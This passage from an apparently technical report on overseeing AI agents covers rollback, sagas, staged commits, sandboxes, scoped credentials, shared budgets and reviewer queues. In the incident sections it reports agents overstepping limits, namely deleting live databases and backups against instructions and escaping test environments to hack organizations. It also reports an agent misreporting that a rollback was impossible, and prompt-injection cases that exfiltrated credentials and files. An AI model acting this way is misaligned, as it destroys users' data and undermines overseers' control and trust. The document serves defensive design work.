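An undo can also remove someone else's work. In Git, "undo the last commit" is safe only if the agent's commit is still the last one. When a colleague had committed in the meantime, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In a database test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database was then back in its starting state, so a test that compares only the starting and final states would have counted the undo as a success.

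In all these tests, the later change was complete before the undo began. Waghmare and Sufi did not test what happens when another agent writes during the undo, when a check-to-use gap would appear.

### Sagas

Database engineers faced a similar problem with transactions that lasted for hours. Holding locks for that long blocked everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a task into a series of short transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which commits on its own and releases its locks. Each step *T*ᵢ comes with a compensating transaction *C*ᵢ. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run. Either the whole task succeeds,

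*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ,

or it stops after some step *j* and the system compensates for the finished steps in reverse order,

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

A drawback of sagas is that other tasks can see their partial results while they run, so Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a saga as a non-atomic unit.

The compensations have to survive a crash, so Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest storing their code in the database before the steps that might need them commit. An agent system needs the same precaution, because an undo plan kept only in the model's context can be lost when the software condenses the conversation, as Summer Yue's original instruction was.

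### A five-step task that fails at step four

Suppose an agent has to organize a training day for 20 employees.

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a room | Cancel the reservation |
| 2 | Take 20 laptops out of the stock count | Add 20 to the stock count |
| 3 | Pay the trainer a $500 deposit | Request a refund |
| 4 | Book 20 train seats | Cancel the seats |
| 5 | Email the invitations | None |

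The train has only 12 seats left, so step 4 fails. That step is its own transaction, so the booking system discards it and there are no seats to cancel. The harness then requests the refund, adds 20 to the stock count and cancels the room. The full sequence is *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁. The agent never sends the invitations. A step without a compensation belongs at the end, where no later step can fail and require undoing it.

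Undoing steps in reverse order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If one step creates a folder and the next puts a file in it, the system has to remove the file before the folder.

Each compensation also has to allow for changes others have made since the original step. If the stock count began at 50, step 2 reduced it to 30, and another team then took 5 laptops, the count is now 25. Compensating for step 2 by adding 20 correctly gives 45. Writing back the original 50 would lose the other team's update. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of an airline, which must cancel a reservation by subtracting one from the current number of reservations rather than restoring the old number.

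Meanwhile, outsiders saw bookings for a training day that never took place. Another team found the room taken and paid for a hotel. The low stock count may have triggered an order for more laptops, and the trainer may have turned down other work. The compensations do not undo any of these effects.

A compensation can fail too. The harness can retry a refund later if the refund service is down, but if the refund code has a bug, every retry will probably fail. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having a second version of the compensation that works differently, or asking a programmer to fix the fault and then continuing from the same point. They note that a waiting saga holds no locks, so it does little harm to others. Waiting does more harm in the training day example, because the harness can't cancel the room until it has dealt with the refund, and a reserved room keeps other people out as a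 lock would.

The harness could also recover forwards. If it saves the agent's state before step 4, the agent can go back to that point and look for a later train, leaving the first three steps in place. This suits agents because a model can find an alternative that nobody programmed. But the new plan may differ from the one a person approved, so it should count as a new request.

Sagas also extend to parallel work. If a lead agent has started subagents, the system stops all of them, discards their unfinished steps and compensates for the finished ones. It undoes a subagent's steps before any steps that the lead completed before starting that subagent.

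### Cascading rollback

Suppose agent A changes the format of a database, agent B writes a program for the new format, and agent C writes a user guide for the program. If the overseer undoes A's change, B's program stops working and C's guide describes a broken program. B and C then have to undo their work too, which is called a cascading rollback.

An overseer can find the affected work by starting at the faulty write in the precedence graph and following the read-from arrows forward. The number of affected changes grows quickly. If two agents build on each change before anyone notices the fault, the overseer has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 other changes to consider after three rounds.

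But a step can read a value without depending on it. Garcia-Molina and Salem let the system compensate for one parallel step without first undoing another that read its result. This works for a traveller who saw that one flight was full and booked another, because a later cancellation on the full flight doesn't harm the new booking. It is wrong for B, whose program needs a format that no longer exists. So the arrows show which work to inspect, but someone still has to judge whether to undo it.

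Restarting agents from saved states can cascade in the same way. In an example from Garcia-Molina and Salem, a parent process saves its state, completes a step and then starts a child, which later saves its own state. After a crash, the parent has to go back to a point before that step. The child's saved state depends on the undone step, so it is useless and the child has to start again from the beginning.

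A cascade can also reach an action that cannot be undone. If C has already emailed the guide to customers, undoing A's change would leave them with false instructions. The overseer must then either send a correction or keep A's change and repair its faults. Databases avoid cascades by hiding a transaction's changes until it commits. If an agent's changes are hidden in the same way, other agents must wait or use an older version, perhaps for several minutes.

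### Retries that duplicate effects

Suppose an agent pays a $500 invoice and the payment goes through, but the reply gets lost. The agent can't tell this apart from a failed payment. If it tries again, the company pays $1,000 in total. If 1 per cent of replies get lost and the agent always retries, a batch of 1,000 payments will include about 10 duplicates.

The usual fix is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to an intended action. The payment service records every key it has processed. When the same key arrives again, the service returns the earlier result without paying again. The harness should create and save the key before the first attempt, because if a restarted model writes a new request with a new key, the service will treat it as a new payment. Compensations need keys as well, or a retried refund may pay the customer twice.

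*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, describes a fault in which software replays old actions after a restart instead of compensating for them. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers include any way to roll back.

Lyu and colleagues distinguish writes that don't depend on the old value, such as setting a configuration key, from writes that build on it, such as adding an entry to a list. Replaying the first kind, which they call harmless, is safe only if nobody else has changed the value in the meantime. If agent A sets a service to version 1 and agent B then upgrades it to version 2, a late retry by A returns the service to version 1. A harness should therefore use idempotency keys or version checks even for idempotent actions.

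### Tools with an undo built in

The inverse of an action often has to exist before the action runs. After an agent has deleted a database, no script can work out what was in it. CoAgent, the system by Lyu and colleagues that lets agents run in a fixed order of rank, therefore requires each tool that changes something to have three parts:

1. **Prepare** runs just before the action and saves whatever the undo will need. For a database deletion, it saves a copy of the tables and their contents.
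2. **Execute** carries out the action.
3. **Reverse** is a self-contained script that puts back the earlier state. The system can run it at any time without asking the model.

The system deletes the saved copy when the agent commits, so this kind of undo handles conflicts during a run but not mistakes discovered the next day. In the test where another agent built tools on request, all 12 tools that changed something had a working reverse script. However, a script restores only what the prepare step saved. If a service emails customers after it starts, reversing the start won't recall the emails.

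CoAgent holds back calls to tools whose effects can't be reversed, such as external mail and payments, until every lower-ranked agent has committed. By then, none of those agents can still change the facts behind a payment. The rule doesn't check whether the payment should be made, so an agent that has misread the invoice will still pay the wrong amount after the wait.

Designs differ on who writes the compensations. According to *POLAR* (2026), which describes a system that looks for ways to reverse an action before allowing it, SagaLLM has a language model write them while planning the task. STRATUS uses a separate undo agent, which works back through a stack of completed actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) pairs each action with its compensation in advance, logs what happened and runs the compensations in reverse order without relying on the model to reason about the failure.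 Fixed pairs look safer for known tools, because compensations run when something has gone wrong, and the model's understanding of the situation may be part of the problem.

### Cordon and staged effects

A system can avoid much of this repair by holding effects back until it has checked them. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that treats a whole agent task as one transaction, even if it takes many model turns. It has three phases:

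1. **Prepare.** The agent works normally, but its file changes go into a private copy, which Chen and colleagues call shadow state. The agent can read its own changes there, and nobody else can. Messages and other external actions go into an outbox.
2. **Validate.** The system checks the file changes, the waiting messages, the agent's permissions and the origin of the information it used, all together.
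3. **Commit or abort.** If the checks pass, the system copies the changes into the real files and releases the messages. If not, it discards both.

Their rule for committing is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

Task *T* may commit only if it satisfies the constraints *C*ₜ in force at that moment (the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy), its external effects *E* are still in the outbox, and the system can still undo the task's writes *W* and deletions *D*.

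Checking the task as a whole catches harm that no single step reveals. In one example, an agent investigates a fault by reading logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each step is routine. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and that the summary came from the logs, so it can stop the message even if the key no longer appears in it word for word. The commit is also a natural moment for a person to review the task.

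Staging doesn't make the whole commit atomic. Cordon can move all the file changes into place together, but it releases external messages separately and can't take them back. If it crashes partway through, it checks its records and either finishes or undoes the file changes, depending on whether they still match its saved plan. It resends a message only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt did not complete. If the crash interrupted a command, Cordon flags it for manual review because it can't determine how far the command got.

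Chen and colleagues built 45 risky tasks, such as leaking a secret through a command or deleting many files at once. An agent without protection caused the harmful effect in all 45. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45, but the tasks come from five families of risk that its rules were designed to cover. The result shows that checking whole tasks can work when the relevant rule exists, but it is weaker evidence that Cordon would stop harms nobody anticipated.

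They measured rollback separately, in 15 trials of five failed tasks, and compared Cordon with Git commands that developers often use for this purpose.

| Method | Median time for the undo | Median leftover file differences | Trials in which work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

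Git's restore and reset commands failed because they ignore files that Git isn't tracking. Adding a clean-up command removed those files but didn't restore changed file permissions. Cordon's undo is fast because the system does most of the work beforehand. Cordon took 179 milliseconds from the start of the failed step to the end of the check that work could resume, compared with 100 to 111 milliseconds for the Git methods. These times are negligible compared with the time a model spends thinking.

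Cordon added moderate overhead to whole tasks. The average risky task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when a person approved everything, including the wait for approval. Rejecting risky tasks reduced the average to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped early. Cordon requested 36 to 45 approvals across the 45 tasks, depending on the policy. On harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks, agents scored about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0 per cent with it and 87.5 per cent without it on one benchmark, and 100 per cent in both cases on the other).

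Many tasks need the result of an external action before they can continue. An agent that needs a booking number, for example, can't leave the booking in an outbox. Cordon either blocks tools it can't observe or records that they have crossed its boundary. None of the tests had several agents competing for the same files, so they don't show how often a private copy would be out of date by the time it was committed.

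### Atomicity defined by meaning

Sun and colleagues define atomicity by whether a piece of work makes sense as a whole. With this "semantic atomicity", the effects of a group of model steps, tool calls and file changes become visible only after the required operations and checks succeed. If any of these fail, the system rolls back or compensates for whatever effects it can.

Their own agent analyses data in cycles. In each cycle, it explores the data, runs code and checks the result. If the check passes, the cycle commits. If it fails, the agent tries again, up to twice, and the system keeps the failed attempt out of the workspace and the agent's memory.

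The check uses error messages, a model's review of the work and a measure of whether the code depends on the evidence. For an output of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the model's confidence is

exp((1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities. The system calculates this with and without the evidence the agent collected. If the evidence hardly changes the model's confidence in a decision, the agent may have guessed, so the system orders a retry. This is a test of support rather than truth, and a well-supported mistake can still commit.

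Sun and colleagues tested the agent on KramaBench, a set of 104 data analysis tasks. The 10.6 per cent improvement they report is in percentage points, from 64.0 for Claude Code to 74.6 for their agent, both running on the same Qwen model. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the gain was only 3.2 points, from 74.2 to 77.4, and the cost was about five times as high.

A smaller experiment is more relevant to rollback. The full system scored 90.0 on one group of tasks, but 78.3 when the researchers let failed attempts stay in the workspace and in memory. Leftovers from failed work therefore seem to mislead an agent, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of files from that of memories. The tasks also involved no payments, messages or other external effects, so the results don't show that the system can undo those.

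### The agent's memory as state

An agent's beliefs are a kind of state too, and undoing an action doesn't change them. *Revisable by Design* separates what the agent believes from what it has changed in the world, and notes that the two have different rules for rollback. Problems arise when a system rolls back only one of them.

| | The agent remembers the action | The agent has forgotten it |
|---|---|---|
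| **The effect remains** | Memory matches the world | The agent may repeat it, for example by paying an invoice again |
| **The system has undone the effect** | The agent may rely on something that is gone, such as a deleted database | Memory matches the world, but the agent may repeat its mistake |

A model also can't simply ignore what it has read. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents a long series of interactions, asking them to go back to an earlier point, and then asking questions they should answer as if nothing later had happened. ChronoMem saves a snapshot of the agent's whole long-term memory every time it changes. A rollback restores one snapshot, and the agent can then read only from that version.

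On one benchmark, a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) answered 0.8 per cent of questions correctly when it received only an instruction to disregard later events. It answered 21.3 per cent correctly when it also received the full history, 35.5 per cent when its memory was searched for relevant passages, and 53.8 per cent with ChronoMem. The models in these tests had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and today's much larger models may be better at following such an instruction. But restoring a snapshot removes the unwanted information from the memory store, which an instruction does not do.

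ChronoMem also lets a user describe the version they want in ordinary language, such as "go back to before the Paris trip", but it picked the right version only 33.4 per cent of the time on that benchmark and 20.5 per cent on another. An overseer should choose the version by its identifier instead, which ChronoMem also allows.

Su and colleagues state several other limits. ChronoMem does not undo external effects, which is dangerous when memory is rolled back, because an agent that has forgotten a payment may make it again. They did not test the system with many users or sessions changing memory at once. ChronoMem keeps a single line of history and discards the later versions after a rollback, so an overseer who might need them as evidence should copy them first.

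An agent that forgets everything after a rollback may make the same mistake again. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent that abandons an approach returns to an earlier state with a short note about what went wrong. For oversight, the note should also list any effects that remain, such as "the deposit went out and the refund is pending". The harness should write this list from its own log. If a malicious web page caused the fault, a note written by the misled agent could carry the page's instructions into the restored state.

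### Can reversibility replace prior approval?

If an overseer can undo an action, it seems wasteful to make the agent wait for permission. Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy follows this reasoning by letting an agent make restorable changes and report them afterwards. The agent must ask before taking compensable actions, unless they fit within a budget approved in advance.

Saving copies of files before an agent changes them may do little to reduce approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of agents doing tasks in areas such as banking, travel and customer service. In 1,209 harmless runs, their policy would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for a simple rule that asks before every write. Saving copies beforehand removed only one of those requests. Most of the writes in these tasks probably affect other people or outside systems, which leaves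 little to restore. Coding agents might benefit more because they mostly edit files, but this test didn't include them.

Whether it is worth asking also depends on what happens if the undo fails. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if nobody can undo it, *r* the chance that the undo works and *d* the damage done before then. The expected loss from acting without approval is

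*p*[(1 − *r*)*L* + *d*].

Two changes can both count as restorable even though only one is worth reviewing. Suppose 2 per cent of actions are wrong and a review costs $5. If an agent edits a draft worth $1,000, the undo works 99 per cent of the time, and an error does $10 of damage in the meantime, the expected loss is 40 cents, so the review can be skipped. If it changes a database worth $1 million, the undo works 95 per cent of the time, and an error does $5,000 of damage in the meantime, the expected loss is $1,100, so a review is worthwhile even if the reviewer catches only one error in ten.

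The agent is also an unreliable source on whether an undo will work. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service for building software by chatting with an AI, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out. By Lemkin's account, he had told the agent to make no changes, and after the deletion it told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried a rollback anyway, and it restored the data.

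The opposite mistake, assuming that an action can be undone when it cannot, is worse. Mallett reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026) that a coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, names the company as PocketOS and says that the agent found a key in the code, used it to reach the database, and deleted the backups as well. Smith's account is a community blog post, so its details are less certain. If Smith is right, the deletion seemed reversible because there were backups, but the agent had access to those too.

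Backups that survive may still be incomplete. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how, in July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system and destroyed its database. The backups recovered only part of the data. Because the agent misidentified the system, a rule that let it make changes freely in test systems would have allowed the deletion.

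None of these accounts is a full technical investigation, but they agree with the controlled tests. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. Someone has to have tested the recovery, the agent must not be able to damage the saved copies, and the undo has to preserve later work and leave no external effects behind.

When all of those conditions hold, an overseer can reasonably rely on undo instead of requiring prior approval, as with edits in an agent's private copy of a repository. In shared state, this works only until other agents build on the change, so the overseer has to find any fault before then.

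## Sandboxes and limits on reach

A sandbox is an environment that limits what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do, so there is less to undo. Unlike approval and undo, a sandbox doesn't depend on someone judging particular actions. An agent with no connection to the live database can't delete it, whether the agent has made a mistake or is following an attacker's instructions.

### Two senses of isolation

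"Isolation" means different things for sandboxes and databases. A sandbox separates an agent from the files, networks and accounts outside it. In a database, transaction isolation limits how the actions of several agents can interleave, and serializability is a strong form of it.

A system can have effective sandboxing without serializability, or serializability without effective sandboxing. Suppose two agents share a locked-down container with no network connection, and one agent's change to a settings file disappears in a lost update. The sandbox has still worked, since nothing outside it changed. If instead an agent works alone on a customer database and uploads the whole customer table to a public website, the run is serializable because there was no other agent to interleave with, even though the data has been exposed.

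### File and network limits

Claude Code and Codex can both run an agent's commands on the user's computer, inside limits that the operating system enforces. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can write only to the working directory, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, and they can't connect to any website until someone allows it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes similar limits for Codex, with the network off and writes confined to the workspace. Codex applies these limits by default, but Claude Code users have to turn the sandbox on.

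Codex also makes Git's history folder read-only, so an agent normally can't commit without asking to leave the sandbox. Claude Code allows commits but blocks changes to Git's settings and to the scripts that Git runs automatically.

Claude Code's limits on reading are much looser. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. The sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and tool servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. Anthropic suggests running the whole program inside a container or similar wrapper to put everything behind one boundary.

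This kind of sandbox doesn't clean up after an agent. If the agent stops halfway through a task, its changes stay in the working directory, mixed with the user's own work. On Linux, a killed Claude Code session can also leave empty, read-only placeholder files where settings files would go. Later sessions then can't save permission choices there until someone deletes the placeholders.

### Containers and virtual machines

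A container gives programs their own view of files and processes, while a virtual machine also runs its own operating system. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes both. In the claude.ai chat product, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, where files last only for that session. Stopping an agent there leaves no files to clean up, but any unfinished work is lost.

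Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Of the user's files, the virtual machine can reach only the folders the user selects and a settings folder. Each folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Changes in the writable folders remain after the agent stops, and the sandbox can't detect whether they are finished.

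Several agents may share one sandbox. Claude Code's subagents run in the same process as the main agent and use the same sandbox settings, so a website the user allows for the session is open to all of them. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model reviews actions, each command instead lists the extra websites it needs, and the permission ends when that command does. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises using separate environments for workloads that must not share data.

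Strong isolation also makes an agent harder to watch. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Separate working copies

A Git worktree is a separate working directory that has its own files and branch but shares the repository's history. Each agent can edit its own copy, and someone merges the results later.

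*I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't* describes what can go wrong without a sandbox. The author had several agents working in a single copy of a repository, and had just warned a new one to check what was staged (marked for inclusion in the next commit) before committing. Minutes later, the author staged two files and committed them without checking.

Git commits everything staged in a working copy, no matter who staged it. The commit therefore also deleted 32 other files, which two agents had marked for deletion before finishing the related work. Nothing was lost, because the replacements already contained what mattered from those files. If a replacement had been unfinished, the commit would have removed the old material without a complete replacement.

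Separate worktrees would have prevented this. Each has its own staging area, so the author's commit could have included only what was staged in the author's own worktree. A written rule gave much weaker protection, as the person who wrote it broke it within minutes.

Git doesn't allow the same branch to be open in two worktrees at once. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* explains that two worktrees updating the same branch could cause race conditions and lost commits. But worktrees don't prevent every conflict. A new Claude Code worktree normally starts from the project's main branch. Claude Code downloads the latest version of that branch only if nobody has done so in the past 24 hours, so an agent can start from code that is almost a day old.

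A worktree is also a poor sandbox. Claude Code stops an agent in a worktree from using its editing tools on the main copy or redirecting Git there. But it doesn't track which files other shell commands write, so an ordinary copy command can still overwrite a file in the main copy unless something else blocks it. This is a reason to use a sandbox along with a worktree.

A stopped agent can leave several things behind in this arrangement:

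- **Files.** Claude Code deletes a subagent's worktree if the subagent finishes without changes, and keeps it if there is work in it. Someone still has to work out whether that work is complete.
- **Locks.** Claude Code locks a worktree while an agent is using it, so that a clean-up can't delete it. If a background session dies, a later clean-up releases the lock.
- **Secrets.** Users can have Claude Code copy files of passwords and keys into every new worktree. Twenty worktrees then hold twenty copies.
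- **Permissions.** If a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, the rule usually applies in every other worktree of that repository. It remains in force after the original worktree is gone.

Codex keeps the 15 most recent worktrees by default and saves a snapshot before it deletes an older one. If 20 agents finish overnight, a reviewer may find only 15 worktrees and have to restore the other five from snapshots.

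### Credentials limited in scope and time

An agent with a powerful key can do damage from inside a tight sandbox, because the key works on systems outside it. According to Smith, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found the key it used in the code. It is safer to give each agent a key that works only for its own task and only for a short time.

Cowork keeps the user's passwords and keys outside the virtual machine. The machine gets a token with fewer permissions that lasts for one session. Anthropic can cancel this token without cancelling the user's login. If each agent had its own token, an overseer could cut off one agent and leave the others running. An agent's access also ends when its token expires, even if no one sends a stop command.

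Codex's cloud version makes secrets available only during setup, for instance to download private software, and removes them before the agent starts. The agent therefore can't leak them, but it also can't use them for the task.

Claude Code can hide a key while still letting commands use it. Commands inside the sandbox get a meaningless placeholder, and a program outside replaces it with the real key, but only in requests to websites the user has chosen. If a command prints the placeholder in a log, the real key isn't exposed. The agent can still misuse the key at those websites. For example, it can delete branches if a hidden GitHub key allows that, so the key should have few permissions.

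Cancelling a credential, like replacing a leaked key, only stops further use of that credential. An agent may also have created a new login, which someone has to find and cancel separately.

Someone also has to test these limits with the account the agent will actually use. The shared-checkout write-up describes a change meant to stop one group's database queries from reading another group's data. The report on the change listed 911 tests passed, 29 skipped and none failed, but the only test of the new protection was among those skipped. When that test ran, it failed because the queries used an administrator account that the database exempts from such limits.

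If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a component isn't installed, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Anyone who relies on the sandbox should turn on the setting that prevents Claude Code from starting in that case.

### Why limits on each agent do not limit the group

Suppose a company lets each of 20 agents spend up to $100 a day on cloud servers, but the owner would accept a total of at most $1,000 a day. If every agent spends $80, the group spends $1,600, yet a reviewer who checks each agent's log separately will find every agent within its limit.

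A limit on how much each agent may delete doesn't limit the total. If each agent may delete 5 per cent of a table's original records, 20 agents that pick different records can empty it. Setting the limit at 5 per cent of the remaining records helps only somewhat, because 20 agents can still reduce the table to 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, of its original size.

If each of *n* agents has a quota of *q*, together they can use up to *nq*. To keep the total within a budget *B*, each quota must be no more than *B*/*n*, or $50 in this case. But then an agent that needs $80 for a useful job can't do it, even if the other 19 spend nothing. The number of agents may also vary. A Claude Code workflow can start up to 1,000, which would leave each with $1.

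Limits on access fail in the same way. In the earlier example, one agent was allowed to copy customer records into a folder, and another was allowed to publish the folder.

Agents can also overload a service they share. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that sustained, high-volume agent activity caused an outage of an internal software service in July.

### A shared budget

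The reservations that Peng used for pending approvals can also limit a whole group. All the agents draw on one budget through a program that keeps the accounts:

1. Before spending anything, an agent asks to reserve the most that its action could cost.
2. The program adds this amount to everything the group has spent or reserved. If the total is within the budget, it records the reservation.
3. After the action, the program replaces the reservation with the actual cost and frees the rest.

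Let *S* be the amount spent, *R* the amount reserved and *a* the new request. The program grants the request only if

*S* + *R* + *a* ≤ *B*.

The group can't overspend, because only a new reservation can raise *S* + *R*, and the program refuses any reservation that would take the total past *B*. As with re-checks at execution, the program has to check and record each reservation in a single atomic step.

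The drawback is that agents may have to wait even when the budget would cover all their jobs. Suppose 20 agents each have a ten-minute job that could cost up to $100 but turns out to cost $40. The jobs cost $800 in all, which is within the $1,000 budget. But each agent has to reserve $100 before it starts, so only ten can start right away and the other ten have to wait.

| Round | Spent so far | Left to reserve | Agents that run |
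|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | $400 | $600 | 6 |
| 3 | $640 | $360 | 3 |
| 4 | $760 | $240 | 1 |

The work takes 40 minutes instead of 10. Better estimates shorten the wait. If each agent could safely reserve only $50, all 20 would start at once. But letting agents start with a low estimate and request more later is risky. If all 20 need $60, each will hold $50 and wait for another $10, and none can finish, which is the same kind of deadlock that occurs with locks.

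When an agent is killed, its reservation remains in place. If the agent stopped after paying but before reporting the cost, the program can't determine whether the money was spent. The program should keep the reservation until someone checks with the seller, because releasing it too early could let the group overspend.

Like Peng's checker, the program can't control spending that bypasses it, so it should hold the only payment card. A similar program can limit deletions if it counts records instead of dollars and holds the only credential that can delete them.

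### What a tight sandbox blocks

Sandboxes greatly reduce the attention that agents need from people. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84 per cent because the agent no longer had to ask about commands that stayed inside the sandbox.

Sandboxes can stop harm that an agent has no reason to suspect. In a test at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included an instruction to send cloud login details to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the agent's own user, so it didn't look like an attack. Blocking access to either the file containing the login details or the outside address would have prevented the leak.

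Much useful work needs something outside the sandbox. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect even to a server that the user has allowed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", since people have to set up each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Some users turn off permission prompts instead of using a sandbox.

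Each exception weakens the sandbox, sometimes more than it appears to. For example, a user may let one Docker command run outside the sandbox because the project needs it. That command takes its instructions from a file in the working directory, which the agent can edit. The agent can therefore put any instructions in the file and have Docker run them with the user's full access.

Most of the harm in the reported cases happened through agents' access to outside systems, although nobody has made a systematic count. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted branches on a remote server, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster, and one that tried to change the structure of a live database. An agent confined to its own copy of the files could not have done any of these things. However, the tasks may have required some outside access, and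 a sandbox can't distinguish a deletion the user wanted from one the user didn't.

A sandbox that allows only approved network addresses can still let data out. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its sandbox permitted that address. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files there using an attacker's key, which put them in the attacker's account. Anthropic concluded that allowing an address means allowing everything an agent can do there, and it now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own token.

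An agent's work can also cause harm after the agent has stopped. Code that is harmless in a sandbox may be dangerous once a person merges it and runs it on a live system. Claude Code blocks changes to some files that other programs run automatically, such as the startup files a terminal runs when it opens. It can't block the code the user asked for, so someone has to review that code before it leaves the sandbox.

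Agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments in 2026 and broke into other organizations' systems, according to OpenAI and ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). An overseer therefore also needs a way to notice and stop an agent that escapes containment. OpenAI responded to the escapes with more isolated sandboxes and tighter internet access, but also with stricter alignment requirements and much more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning.

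## Human approval as a bottleneck

Someone has to decide which actions outside the sandbox should go ahead. The usual solution is an approval gate, where an agent must wait for a person's consent before acting.

Capacity (how many requests the reviewer can answer in an hour) and attention (how carefully they read each one) limit an approval gate. The reviewer can raise either by lowering the other. At 40 requests an hour, they have 90 seconds for each, which is enough to read 375 words at 250 words a minute. At 120 requests an hour, they have 30 seconds for each and can read only 125 words. When too many agents share a gate, either the agents wait or the reviewer approves some requests without reading them in full.

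### The queue for one reviewer

Suppose a reviewer can answer 40 requests an hour and each agent sends 6. Six agents send 36 an hour, which keeps the reviewer busy 90 per cent of the time. Requests arrive unevenly, and some take longer to answer than others. When several arrive together they form a queue, and the reviewer has so little spare time that clearing it takes a long while.

The simplest model of this is called M/M/1. It has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random at an average rate λ, and answering times that vary at random around an average of 1/μ. (Each M stands for "memoryless", because the time that has already passed gives no clue to how much longer the next request or answer will take.) If λ is less than μ, the mean time from a request to its answer is

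1 / (μ − λ).

| Agents | Requests an hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Mean time from request to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 15% | 1.8 minutes |
| 3 | 18 | 45% | 2.7 minutes |
| 5 | 30 | 75% | 6 minutes |
| 6 | 36 | 90% | 15 minutes |
| 7 | 42 | More than all of it | Keeps growing |

These times include the 1.5 minutes that the reviewer spends on the answer, so a request waits an average of 4.5 minutes before the reviewer starts on it with five agents, and 13.5 minutes with six. With six agents, about one request in seven takes more than half an hour, by which time the facts behind it may have changed. With seven agents, the queue keeps growing because requests arrive faster than the reviewer can answer them.

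If two reviewers share the queue from six agents instead of one, the mean time falls from 15 minutes to 1.9. Reducing the number of requests also helps. The sandbox in Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84 per cent, and with the same cut here, one reviewer could serve 41 agents before the queue grew without limit. This estimate is optimistic because a sandbox removes the easy requests, and the remaining ones probably take longer to judge.

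### Agents that stop and wait

In the M/M/1 model, requests keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue gets. This suits agents that keep working after they ask for approval. For example, an agent may request permission to delete old files, then start on another part of the job and soon send a second request.

An agent that stops until it gets an answer can have only one request in the queue at a time. Seven such agents can never have more than seven requests waiting, but more of them sit idle when the reviewer can't keep up.

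The right model for this case is a finite-source queue, which engineers have long used for a mechanic who looks after a fixed number of machines. Let *n* be the number of agents and *a* the number of requests an agent sends per hour of work, divided by the number the reviewer can answer per hour. Here *a* is 6/40, or 0.15. The probability that the reviewer has nothing to do is

*p*₀ = 1 / Σ [*n*! / (*n* − *k*)!] *a*^*k*, summed from *k* = 0 to *n*,

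and the average number of agents at work is (1 − *p*₀)/*a*.

| Agents | At work, on average | Waiting, on average | Mean time from request to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 minutes |
| 7 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 3.6 minutes |
| 10 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 6.1 minutes |
| 20 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20 minutes |

The number of agents at work cannot exceed 1/*a*, or about 6.7, because that many agents produce as many requests as the reviewer can answer. Going from 10 agents to 20 therefore adds less than half an agent's worth of work. An idle agent costs little in model fees, but it may hold a lock or a budget reservation that other agents need.

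Most real agents fall between the two models. They keep working until everything left to do depends on the answer, and then they stop.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

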